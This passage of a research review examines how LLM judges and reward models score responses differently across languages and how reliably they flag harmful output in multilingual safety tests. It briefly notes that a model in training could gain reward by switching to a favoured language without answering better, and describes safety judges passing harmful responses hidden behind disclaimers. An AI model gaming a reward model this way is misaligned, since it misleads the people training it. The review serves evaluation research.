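| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The prompted judges' averages differ by half a point between Hindi and Italian. The published significance tests imply that language accounts for about 1% of the variation in these judges' individual scores and 1 to 7% of the variation in the reward models' scores. Most of the variation comes from the responses, as it should. But even a small shift matters when it moves a whole language's scores in the same direction.

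Zhou and colleagues compared the scores with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl. For the reward models, the rank correlation was −0.81, so languages with less web text generally scored higher. The correlation was weaker for the prompted judges, whose scores may also depend on the writing system. All ten languages with a non-Latin script scored higher than every Latin-script language except Turkish and Vietnamese. Japanese, for example, scored above Indonesian, which has much less text on the web.

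"Lower-resource" is relative here. Zhou and colleagues class 17 of the languages as high-resource, including Hindi, and the other six as mid-resource. The study therefore can't show how judges score Yorùbá or Swahili.

Most evaluators ranked Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top, but the languages' average scores were almost uncorrelated between some pairs of evaluators. The clearest exception to this ranking was M-Prometheus, the only one trained specifically for multilingual evaluation. It gave English its fourth-highest average score, and on safety it was strictest in Arabic and Hebrew.

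Zhou and colleagues then tested two newer judges on two of the categories:

| Judge and category | Gap between highest and lowest language | Rank correlation with web share | Gap in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 20 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini, difficult chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14 points |
| Qwen3-32B, safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 33 points |
| Qwen3-32B, difficult chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | 30 points |

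The gaps in the second column are for single judges, so they can't be compared directly with the half-point gap above, which is an average over four judges. For comparison, Llama 3.1 70B alone had a gap of 1.14 on difficult chat. The newer judges clearly have the same tendency. Zhou and colleagues call them frontier judges, but both models date from April 2025, and neither was the strongest in its family. The study includes no newer models, so it doesn't show whether today's best models still grade this way.

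### Why pairwise accuracy can't detect the shift

Suppose a reward model adds 4 points to every response in a second language, and a filter accepts any response that scores above 0:

| | Better response | Worse response | Ranked correctly? | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, English | 2 | −3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Pair 1, second language | 6 | 1 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Pair 2, English | 5 | −1 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
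| Pair 2, second language | 9 | 3 | Yes | 2 of 2 |

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the difference between two scores in the same language. The extra 4 points are in both scores, so they cancel out: (2 + 4) − (−3 + 4) is still 5. The model ranks every pair correctly in both languages. But the filter is applied to each score separately, and in the second language it accepts both bad responses.

Something similar happened with one of the reward models, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, on the safety prompts. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the median, so that half of all responses would pass:

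| | Pairwise accuracy | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 23% |
| Ukrainian | 87% | 67% |

This model scored the worse response to the loaded free-speech question quoted earlier at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the filter blocks it only in English. Judged by pairwise accuracy alone, the model looks usable in both languages.

The largest gap that Zhou and colleagues report between the most and least accepted languages is 43 points, for reward models on difficult chat. This appears to be an average over the four reward models, so a single model's gap can be larger, as with the 44 points between English and Ukrainian. The corresponding figures were 37 points for safety, 34 for chat and 20 for reasoning. Even among languages with pairwise accuracy above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

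The same problem affects training. If a reward model scores Hindi higher than English, a model in training can earn more reward by switching to Hindi, without giving a better answer.

### Is the shift the same for good and bad responses?

Scores differ between languages by more than a constant. Subtracting each language's average score narrows the gap in acceptance rates but doesn't close it. The scores are also more spread out in some languages, with a standard deviation of 5.9 in English and 4.7 in Hindi, Turkish and Persian. After the subtraction, 19% of the remaining variation comes from particular responses that score relatively higher in one language than in another.

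Pairwise accuracy is also less stable than Zhou and colleagues suggest. On chat, Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 99% of pairs correctly in English but only 74% in Hebrew. Another reward model, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, fell from 97% to 56%, barely better than guessing. Hebrew was also one of the languages these models scored highly.

These results suggest that some evaluators are worse at telling good responses from bad ones in less familiar languages. That alone could raise the scores in this study, because every response was the worse one of its pair, and a judge that misses a response's faults will score it higher. The same judge might also miss the better response's strengths and score it lower.

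This could explain why earlier studies seem to find the opposite. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites four of them, including Fu and Liu's, as evidence that judges give lower scores in low-resource languages. Fu and Liu graded only correct answers, so any error by the judge could only lower the scores. Neither study shows how a judge treats good and bad responses in the same language. Zhou and colleagues could check this fairly easily by also grading the better responses, which are already in their dataset.

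### Does uncertainty explain the higher scores?

Zhou and colleagues suspect that judges are more generous when they are uncertain. If a model has only a vague idea of what a good answer in Hindi looks like, it may hold the answer to a lower standard. To measure uncertainty, they calculated how surprising each response was to the language model on which the reward model was built. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) adds up the surprise:

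NLL = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)]

A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.7 to the total, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6.

Researchers often divide this sum by the number of tokens. Zhou and colleagues chose not to, because the software that splits text into tokens breaks less familiar languages into more pieces. These are the averages for one Llama-based reward model, with the number of tokens worked out from the other two columns:

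| Language | Summed NLL | NLL per token | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 34.0 | 278 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.5 | 210 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.5 | 150 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.5 | 107 |

Dividing by the number of tokens removes nearly all the difference between languages. Zhou and colleagues argue that the sum is the better measure because the responses say the same thing in every language, so a higher sum must come from the language.

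But because the per-token figures are flat, the summed NLL mostly reflects how many tokens a response has, and a reward model that favours longer inputs could produce the same correlation. The per-token figures are also implausibly high. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give an NLL of 11.8 per token, and a working language model's should be much lower. An average above 30 suggests a mistake in the calculation. The sums for the Gemma-based reward model, between 559 and 954, are more believable.

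With all the reward models combined, languages with a higher average NLL had higher average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. For individual reward models, the correlation ranged from 0.35, which wasn't statistically significant, to 0.67. It was 0.51 for the Gemma-based model, so the result doesn't rest entirely on the implausible figures.

Other measures of uncertainty avoid the problem with tokens. For two of the prompted judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five judgements of each response and measured how much the judgements differed in meaning. Languages with more varied judgements tended to have higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. This is better evidence for the uncertainty explanation than the NLL results, though a correlation across 23 languages still can't establish that uncertainty causes the higher scores.

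### What uncertainty leaves unexplained

If uncertainty were the whole explanation, knowing a response's language wouldn't help to predict its score once its NLL was known. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three regressions, which predicted scores from NLL alone, from language alone, and from both. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each regression explained in three of the 16 combinations of reward model and category:

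| Reward model and category | NLL alone | Language alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B, reasoning | 21.9% | 0.7% | 24.6% |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, safety | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| Skywork-LLaMA-8B, difficult chat | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% |

Adding language as a predictor alongside negative log-likelihood (NLL) significantly improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations. The improvement was usually about 3 percentage points, but it was 19 points for Skywork-LLaMA-8B on difficult chat.

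They also fitted a separate regression within each language. If surprising content alone raised scores, more surprising responses should score higher than less surprising ones in the same language. The results on difficult chat were contradictory. For BTRM-Qwen-2-7B, the relationship between surprise and score was significantly positive in all 23 languages. For URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, it was significantly negative in all 23, even though languages with a higher average NLL tended to get higher scores from this model. On reasoning, all the significant relationships were positive.

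So the difficulty of individual responses can't fully explain the shift. Something about the language itself also affects the scores. But these regressions have the same weakness as the earlier correlation. Within a language, longer responses usually have a higher summed NLL, so the slopes may partly reflect the effect of length on each reward model's scores.

A model's training data may determine which languages it scores differently. BTRM-Qwen-2-7B, which is built on a model from a Chinese developer, gave its lowest average score to Chinese, and Skywork-LLaMA-8B gave its lowest to English. Both results fit the idea that models are stricter in familiar languages, but the other two reward models were strictest in French and Indonesian. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also suggests that training data may play a role. It measured how consistent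 scores were across languages, rather than how generous they were, and found that a Qwen-based reward model leaned towards Chinese while Llama-based and Gemma-based ones leaned towards English.

### When the two answers are in different languages

In the studies so far, the judge saw text in one language at a time. *Fairness or Fluency?* also had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. The researchers used 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yorùbá. For each question, they paired the correct option with a wrong one. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, picked one of the two under instructions to ignore the language. Every judge except GPT-5.1 saw each pair in both orders.

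When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yorùbá, where two judges did little better than guessing. The gaps between languages were larger in subjects such as psychology and economics than in mathematics and engineering.

For mixed pairs, the researchers measured the preference for English like this:

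preference = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

Suppose a judge choosing between an English answer and a Hindi one is right 90% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% of the time when the Hindi answer is correct. Its preference for English is the difference, 20 points. If the two cases are equally common, it picks the English answer in 60% of comparisons when it should pick it in 50%.

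When the question was in English, most judges preferred the English answer. They may favour English, or they may favour answers in the same language as the question. Questions in the other language help distinguish these explanations. With those questions, Aya Expanse 32B still preferred the English answer for almost every language, while M-Prometheus almost always preferred the answer in the question's language. Prometheus 2's preference depended on the language.

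Averaging over both question languages should largely cancel out any preference for answers in the same language as the question. The average was still positive for most combinations of judge and language, so the judges tended to favour English. The cause may be poor comprehension as much as a preference for English itself, since a judge that can't read a Yorùbá answer properly has some reason to pick the English one.

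The researchers also checked whether judges simply prefer text with low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is per token. An option's wording alone could raise its perplexity, so they asked each judge to answer the multiple-choice question freely, used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the options in the style of that answer, and measured perplexity on the words that carried the answer.

Judges tended to choose the less surprising (lower-perplexity) answer, but the correlations were only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone would explain roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in their preferences. Adding the language to a regression improved the predictions, most for low-resource languages such as Yorùbá and much less for Chinese. The paper concludes that low perplexity can't fully explain the language bias.

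That conclusion is probably right, but the test may exaggerate how much remains unexplained. Perplexity is an average per token, and Zhou and colleagues rejected that kind of measure because it hides how unfamiliar a language is. If it understates the judges' unfamiliarity with Yorùbá, the regression will attribute some of the effect of that unfamiliarity to the language itself.

A preference for English also doesn't appear in every test. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) compared English with Chinese, using GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini. When the two answers were translations of each other, the judges showed no simple preference for English. Language still affected their verdicts on ordinary pairs. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and 14.4% of its preferences changed. These judges could declare a tie, whereas those in *Fairness or Fluency?*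 had to choose. A forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a clear one.

### Generous grades but a preference for English

Zhou and colleagues found that judges are generous to lower-resource languages, while *Fairness or Fluency?* found that most judges choose against them. The same judge can do both. When Aya Expanse 32B graded Zhou and colleagues' responses one at a time, it gave them an average of 4.3 in Hindi and 3.8 in English, but it was also the judge that preferred English answers for almost every language. M-Prometheus was relatively generous to English in its grades, but when a question was in another language, it usually chose the answer in that language over the English one.

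One possible explanation is that judges don't distinguish good answers from bad ones as clearly in a less familiar language. Take an invented judge that would give these scores:

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Bad answer | 2.0 | 2.5 |

If researchers test this judge only on bad answers, it looks half a point too generous in the second language. But when it compares answers across languages, a good English answer beats a bad one in the second language by 2.3 points, while a good answer in the second language beats a bad English one by only 1.9. If the scores are somewhat noisy, the judge will pick the bad answer more often when the good one is in the second language, so it will appear to prefer English. This happens whenever the judge marks down good answers in the second language by more than it marks up bad ones.

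Alternatively, the judge may use different standards in the two tasks. When it grades a Hindi answer on its own, it may apply a standard specific to Hindi text, and that standard may be low. When it compares a Hindi answer with an English one, it has to apply the same standard to both, and may favor the more familiar text. This fits both Zhou and colleagues' idea about uncertainty and the link between perplexity and preference.

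An experiment could help separate these explanations by having the same judge grade good and bad answers in both languages, then compare them in mixed pairs. If its choices match its grades, the first explanation is enough. If it gives a Hindi answer the higher grade but then chooses the English one, its standard must have changed. Neither study did this, and their materials are too different to combine, since one used long responses and the other short multiple-choice answers.

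### Could the translations explain the differences?

Equal scores make sense only if the translated responses are as good as the originals. Zhou and colleagues say that professionals, not machines, translated their data. But Gureja and colleagues, who built the dataset, say they used Google Translate, then had people check the results and remove poor items.

Poor translation would normally lower a response's score, and machine translation is generally worse in lower-resource languages. An accurate judge should therefore have scored those languages lower, so to that extent the objection makes their higher scores more striking. But every response in the study was the worse of its pair, and translation can also hide a fault. If an insulting reply becomes milder in Hindi, for example, it deserves a higher score there.

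Gureja and colleagues checked some translations by asking native speakers to choose the better response in each pair. Their choices matched the original labels 94% of the time in Hindi, 95% in Indonesian and 98% in Spanish, after the researchers had filtered the items and corrected some labels. Before that, agreement was between 80 and 87%. The check shows that the better response is still better after translation but, like pairwise accuracy, it doesn't show whether either response is as good as it was in English.

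Judges may also overrate machine-translated text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, asked GPT-4o to choose between a human-written text and a version machine-translated into another language and back, using 200 items in each of 30 languages. GPT-4o chose the machine-translated version more often in lower-resource languages. English is the only language in Zhou and colleagues' data that isn't translated, so this bias could help explain why the reward models gave English the lowest scores. It could also explain some of the differences among the other languages, if it raises the scores of individual responses as well as affecting comparisons.

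A better test would use texts that are equally good by design. *XQ-MEval* (2026) comes close to this for translation. Its researchers started with good translations from English into nine languages and had GPT-4o insert serious errors. Native speakers removed the unsuitable examples. The researchers then combined errors so that each translation had between one and five, and scored the results with nine automatic metrics. Two of these, COMET and xCOMET, are models trained to score translations, much as reward models score responses. The table shows their average scores out of 100 for translations with three errors:

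| Language | COMET | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| German | 76 | 74 |
| Japanese | 85 | 50 |
| Lao | 79 | 36 |
| Sinhala | 86 | 37 |

Translations with the same number of errors got very different scores in different languages, so differences in translation quality probably can't explain these models' language biases. COMET scored Sinhala ten points above German, while xCOMET scored it 37 points below. Three errors may be worse in one language than in another, but that can't explain why the two models put the languages in opposite orders when scoring the same translations. A prompted judge's scores also differed across three languages in a smaller test.

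The same reasoning applies to Zhou and colleagues' results. All eight evaluators graded the same translations, so any disagreement about a language must come from the evaluators. Translation could still explain the patterns they share, such as the high scores for Hindi and Hebrew. To find out how much of the half-point gap is error, native speakers would have to rate the responses on the same scale as the evaluators.

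## How reliable are judges in multilingual safety tests?

In a safety test, it is usually worse for a judge to pass a harmful response as safe than to flag a safe one. People rarely reread responses that have passed, so the danger usually stays hidden. Flagging a safe response makes the model look worse than it is, but anyone who rechecks the flagged responses can find the error. Missed harm may also be more common in lower-resource languages, where a fixed threshold tends to let more responses through.

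### The joint government exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with public bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts that covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the tests date from around February 2025, so the models are now old.

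A third model acted as the judge. For each response, the judge and the human annotators decided whether it was acceptable and whether it was a refusal:

| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

These rates seem to combine two questions: whether a response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, so much of the 8.3% probably comes from disagreements about what counts as a refusal. Those disagreements matter less, because a polite change of subject can be safe whether or not it counts as a refusal.

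The Japanese team published a full breakdown for one set of prompts, with 400 responses from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable responses the judge passed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable responses the judge flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable refusals the judge didn't recognise | 85 of 152 | 74 of 224 |

Most of the disagreements were about refusals, but the judge also passed 59 of the 111 unacceptable responses (53%). The two models' unacceptable rates would have been about 10% and 3% based on the judge's verdicts alone, compared with 20% and 8% based on the human labels.

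A screening tool for harm mainly has to avoid misses, and the judge in the Japanese study missed more than half of the harmful responses. The team still considers it promising for screening because it never flagged an acceptable response. That result may be partly an artefact, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked and may have accepted its flags too readily. The team recommends hiding the verdicts in future.

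### Warnings followed by harmful content

The most common cause of disagreement was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what kind of sample the test needs and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning. The annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

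Judges can give too much weight to disclaimers in any language. This was common in the English disagreements about privacy, for instance. In a Telugu test, a model answered in English with step-by-step instructions for a deceptive advertising campaign, and the judge accepted them, evidently because a short section on ethics came at the end. Since the answer was in English, better Telugu wouldn't have helped the judge.

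The human standard wasn't entirely clear either. The Cantonese annotator accepted a response with usable details for making fake videos of a public figure because it included a disclaimer and the guidelines seemed to allow such responses. The annotator found this rule questionable. If annotators in other languages were stricter about disclaimers, some of the differences between languages come from the annotators rather than the judge.

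Other errors were harder to excuse. In a French test, a model had to keep a password secret. It declined to reveal the password but included the password itself in the same sentence, and the judge concluded that the model had kept it secret.

### Does the gap follow a language's resources?

Disagreement rates did not consistently rise as training data became scarcer. Japanese and Mandarin are both in the top Joshi class for language resources, yet they had the largest and third-largest disagreement rates. Malay and Swahili have far fewer resources, but their rates were 5% or less. Telugu does fit the expectation that judges get worse with scarcer data.

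The languages weren't tested in the same way, so that isn't enough to conclude that resources don't matter. The Cantonese and Farsi tests used only some of the prompts and left out the attempts to bypass safeguards. That category produced the most disagreements in every other language except English, so the Cantonese and Farsi disagreement rates would probably have been higher with the full set.

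The judge also often read responses in a different language from the prompt. In the Japanese test broken down above, the Japanese team reported that 62% of outputs were in English. One model gave more than 75% of its Telugu responses in English, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the others in Mandarin. A disagreement rate for "Japanese" therefore measures disagreement on Japanese prompts and is weaker evidence of how well the judge reads Japanese.

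The human labels were also limited. Farsi and Telugu had one annotator each. Korean had four reviewers, but they often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. The results come from a single run in each language, although the participants repeated some tests beforehand and found the results reasonably consistent.

The direction of the errors also varied by language. In Farsi, the judge overlooked refusals unless they came at the start of a response. In Swahili, it found more refusals than people did, and it flagged some responses that people considered safe. Correcting scores with error rates pooled across these languages would therefore move some of them in the wrong direction.

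### Agreement in six African languages

The human labels in *TukaBench* are stronger. Its researchers gave the same 50 harmful prompts to five models in six African languages, producing 1,500 responses. Three native speakers sorted each response into the same categories as in SpeechJBB: refused, jailbroken or deflected (here usually because the model had misunderstood). The researchers used the majority label as the reference and left out responses on which all three annotators disagreed.

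The table shows how often three judges matched the human label, along with the share of responses that people labelled as refusals or deflections:

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 36.4% | 22.0% |
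| Yorùbá | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% | 26.8% | 38.8% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% | 26.8% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 63.2% |

The paper's text puts GPT-4.1's agreement in Yorùbá below 60%, but its detailed results give 60.6%.

The deflection label separates refusals from other harmless responses. Without it, the models could appear safer in Igbo than in Swahili, because people judged 22% of Igbo responses jailbroken, compared with 29% in Swahili. But the models refused only 27% of requests in Igbo, compared with 62% in Swahili. Many of the Igbo responses were harmless only because the model misunderstood the request, and a model with better Igbo might comply.

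The researchers attribute the drop in agreement to scarce resources and, in Amharic, to its non-Latin script. The share of refusals probably explains part of it too, because a refusal is usually easy to recognise. GPT-4.1 agrees with people less when fewer responses are refusals, and this pattern also appears within a single language. In Igbo, it matched people on about 72% of responses from the two models that refused roughly half of the requests, but on only 45 to 54% for the three models that refused 14% or less.

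A fairer comparison uses models with similar refusal rates. GPT-4o refused 48% of the Swahili requests, and GPT-5.2 refused 52% of the Igbo ones. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 82% of the Swahili responses and 72% of the Igbo ones. This 10-point gap is less than half the overall gap of 22 points. It is a rough estimate because each figure is based on only about 50 responses, but it suggests that both the language and the mix of responses affect agreement.

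The difference between the best and worst language was 23 points for GPT-4.1 and about 13 for the newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5. Opus was better than GPT-4.1 in Igbo and Yorùbá, but worse in Swahili. Even in their best languages, all three judges disagreed with the human majority on at least a fifth of responses. These figures don't show what kinds of mistakes caused the disagreements, though confusing a refusal with a deflection is much less serious than missing a harmful response.

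### An evaluator tuned to avoid misses

The Japanese judge missed harm and raised no false alarms. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, deliberately tuned its evaluator to miss less harm, which it considered the more dangerous error, and accepted more false alarms. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested this evaluator, which combines several language models, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. On human-labelled responses, it passed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They describe this as the best balance among the evaluators they tried, but say the error rates are still above their target.

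Suppose each judge graded 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful, and kept the error rates measured in its own study:

| | Japanese judge | MLCommons evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses passed | 27 | 8 |
| Safe responses flagged | 0 | 360 |
| Share of responses flagged | 2.3% | 40.2% |

The true share is 5%, so neither figure is a usable estimate of how often the model gives harmful responses. As a first filter before human review, the MLCommons evaluator would catch many more of them, but reviewers would have to read about 400 responses to find 42 harmful ones.

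The evaluator's measured error rates can't hold on the benchmark itself, however. There, it flagged only 11.1% of responses to ordinary prompts and 18.7% of responses to prompts designed to bypass safeguards. If it had flagged 37.9% of safe responses, it would have flagged at least that share of each group, even if no response was harmful. The Rogan-Gladen correction would turn the 18.7% into a harm rate of −42%. On the benchmark, the evaluator must have flagged a far smaller share of safe responses, missed a far larger share of harmful ones, or both.

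Differences between the two sets of responses probably explain the mismatch. The 859 human-labelled responses came from just 15 original prompts and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 prompts and eight models. The labels are also limited because one person alone labelled all but an initial 40 responses. Nine reviewers labelled those 40 and agreed well, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict.

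Maple and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark's unsafe rates as precise. They still consider the evaluator stable enough to rank models, because comparing each model with a fixed reference removes some of the error the models share. This comparison doesn't remove errors that affect one model more than another, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator's errors may vary with the length and format of a response. The published error rates are overall figures, so they can't be used to correct results for a particular language.

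### Can close totals hide large errors?

Some studies report much smaller gaps between judges and people. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested models in four Indian languages. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each response from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as harmful. Human annotators then checked 100 random responses in each language. The paper describes the differences between the judge and the annotators as 5 to 9 points, but its published totals differ by 4 to 8.

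Mondal and colleagues take the totals as evidence of strong agreement. But a total doesn't show whether the judge and the annotators picked the same responses. The last two columns below are the smallest and largest numbers of disagreements that could produce each pair of totals:

| Language | Harmful, people | Harmful, judge | Fewest disagreements | Most disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 80 | 88 | 8 | 32 |
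| Marathi | 71 | 78 | 7 | 51 |
| Punjabi | 68 | 72 | 4 | 60 |
| Hindi | 49 | 54 | 5 | 97 |

The real numbers of disagreements are probably nearer the low end, since a judge that disagreed with people on 97 out of 100 responses would be wrong almost every time. But even a fairly poor judge could produce the Hindi totals. If it missed 10 of the 49 harmful responses and flagged 15 of the 51 safe ones, it would label 54 responses harmful and get 25 of the 100 labels wrong.

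Errors that cancel for one set of responses may not cancel for another. If that same judge graded a safer model with 10 harmful responses in 100, it would report about 34. Readers who trusted the judge because of the small gap in Hindi would then be misled about every later result. Publishing the two-by-two table for each language would show whether errors are cancelling, and it requires no new labels.

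Unlike the judge in the Japanese test, this one seems to overstate harm, since its total was higher than the annotators' in all four languages. It could still have missed many harmful responses.

High item-by-item agreement can also be misleading when one label dominates. People found more than 90% of the French responses to two of the three prompt sets acceptable. A judge that accepted every response to those two sets would therefore have agreed with people more than 90% of the time, which makes the actual judge's 97% agreement less impressive.

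### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

When human labels are scarce, one option is to compare a judge with another judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six judges agreed with each other, without using human labels. The judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, assessed 356 responses in English and in five machine-translated versions. Of these responses, 300 either gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The other 56 answered requests about violence, self-harm and crime.

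The judges answered six questions about each response. These are the results for whether it was safe, with Krippendorff's alpha as the measure corrected for chance:

| Language | Agreement, advice | Alpha, advice | Agreement, violence | Alpha, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| French | 77% | −0.02 | 90% | 0.61 |
| Arabic | 79% | −0.01 | 91% | 0.60 |
| Farsi | 77% | −0.02 | 91% | 0.56 |
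| Hindi | 75% | −0.03 | 90% | 0.48 |
| Telugu | 78% | −0.04 | 90% | 0.42 |

The French and Farsi results for advice are identical on all six questions, so one row is probably a copying error.

On advice, the judges agreed about three quarters of the time, which is no more than chance would predict. They seem to have had different ideas of what "safe" means. Language wasn't the main problem, since translation made little difference. Claude Haiku labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges were more lenient. A majority vote would overrule Haiku, but the right label depends on the safety policy, which the prompt has to state. Agreement was better on violence, though lower in Hindi and Telugu than in English.

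A single judge's consistency across languages doesn't show that its labels are right either. GPT-4o mini gave every advice response the same safety label in all six languages, but those labels could still have been wrong. Gemini was less consistent. It labelled one Hindi response unsafe because it lacked a warning, but accepted the English original, which lacked the same warning.

Even when two judges agree well, they may be making the same mistakes. Suppose each of two judges is wrong on 20% of responses. The table compares judges whose errors are independent with judges whose errors mostly have the same cause:

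| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| They disagree | 32% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% |
| Agreed verdicts that are wrong | 6% | 17% |

When the judges with shared errors agree, they are almost three times as likely to be wrong as the independent judges are when they agree. The judges with shared errors still look more trustworthy because they agree on 90% of responses, compared with 68% for the independent judges.

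Different judges may make the same errors in safety tests. If two judges both treat an opening warning as proof that a response is safe, they will pass the same harmful responses. They may also be less accurate in the same languages. All three judges in *TukaBench* agreed with people least in Amharic, so a vote among them would probably be least reliable in that language.

Disagreement between two judges is more informative than agreement. If they give yes-or-no verdicts, one of them must be wrong whenever they differ, so their average error rate is at least half the share of responses on which they disagree. The same minimum applies to a single judge's verdicts in two languages. A team can calculate it without human labels and send the disputed responses to people first. The team also needs people to check a random sample of the responses on which the judges agree, because those include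 any harm that both judges missed.

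## What reduces errors and bias across languages?

Correcting a benchmark average does not change the judge's individual verdicts, so a filter that relies on them needs either a better judge or better scores. The remedies range from a new prompt, which takes almost no effort, to human review. Each fixes some errors, but all tend to work worst in the languages with the fewest labels.

### Changing the prompt

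*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* compared nine prompting strategies on four open-weight judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The judges gave about 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5 to translations, summaries, answers and maths solutions in 27 languages, 18 of which the study classes as low-resource. Most of the texts were human-written references, so a good judge should have scored them highly.

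The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of strategy only 1.2%. A further 5.6% came from the combination of the two, because a strategy that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore work poorly with another.

The language of the instructions had the most contradictory effects. Translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the text raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 and lowered Aya's by 0.32. Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points in Yorùbá and 1.56 in Hausa. Bad translations may explain some of Aya's drop, since native speakers had checked only a few of them. But Aya's scores also fell by 1.19 in Persian, where the researchers used a verified translation. Gemma's gain is less impressive than it looks because its scores with the plain English prompt were unusually low, and other strategies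 raised them too.

Higher scores don't prove that a judge is more accurate, so the researchers also compared the judges with human ratings of about 12,600 machine translations in 11 African languages. These are the rank correlations for four of the strategies:

| Prompt | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the judge an expert role, such as professional translator | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
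| English instructions, with a note not to penalise other languages | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Instructions in the language of the text | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Translates the text into English first | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The expert role was the safest choice. The study reports an average correlation of 0.483 for this role, but two of the three datasets in that average are entirely in English. On the African languages alone, the average is 0.40.

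Translating the text into English before grading it gave the worst results with three of the four judges. Translation hides grammatical mistakes that the judge is supposed to detect, and a judge that mistranslates the original will grade its own mistranslation. The judge also translated and graded in a single reply, so a separate translation system might do better. Translating first makes more sense when only the meaning matters, as in the *M-GATE* study, where judges that read only English did well.

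Worked examples made little difference. On translations and summaries, the standard deviation of the languages' average scores was 13.3% of the mean with the examples and 13.5% with the plain prompt. The examples were one perfect text and one terrible one, so the judge had no guidance on anything in between.

The study reports a much lower figure of 3.6% for step-by-step reasoning, but the researchers didn't use this strategy on translations, where scores varied most between languages. On summaries alone, reasoning reduced the variation only from 3.1% to 2.1%. The only human ratings outside English were for translations, so the study can't show whether asking for reasons makes a judge more accurate in a low-resource language.

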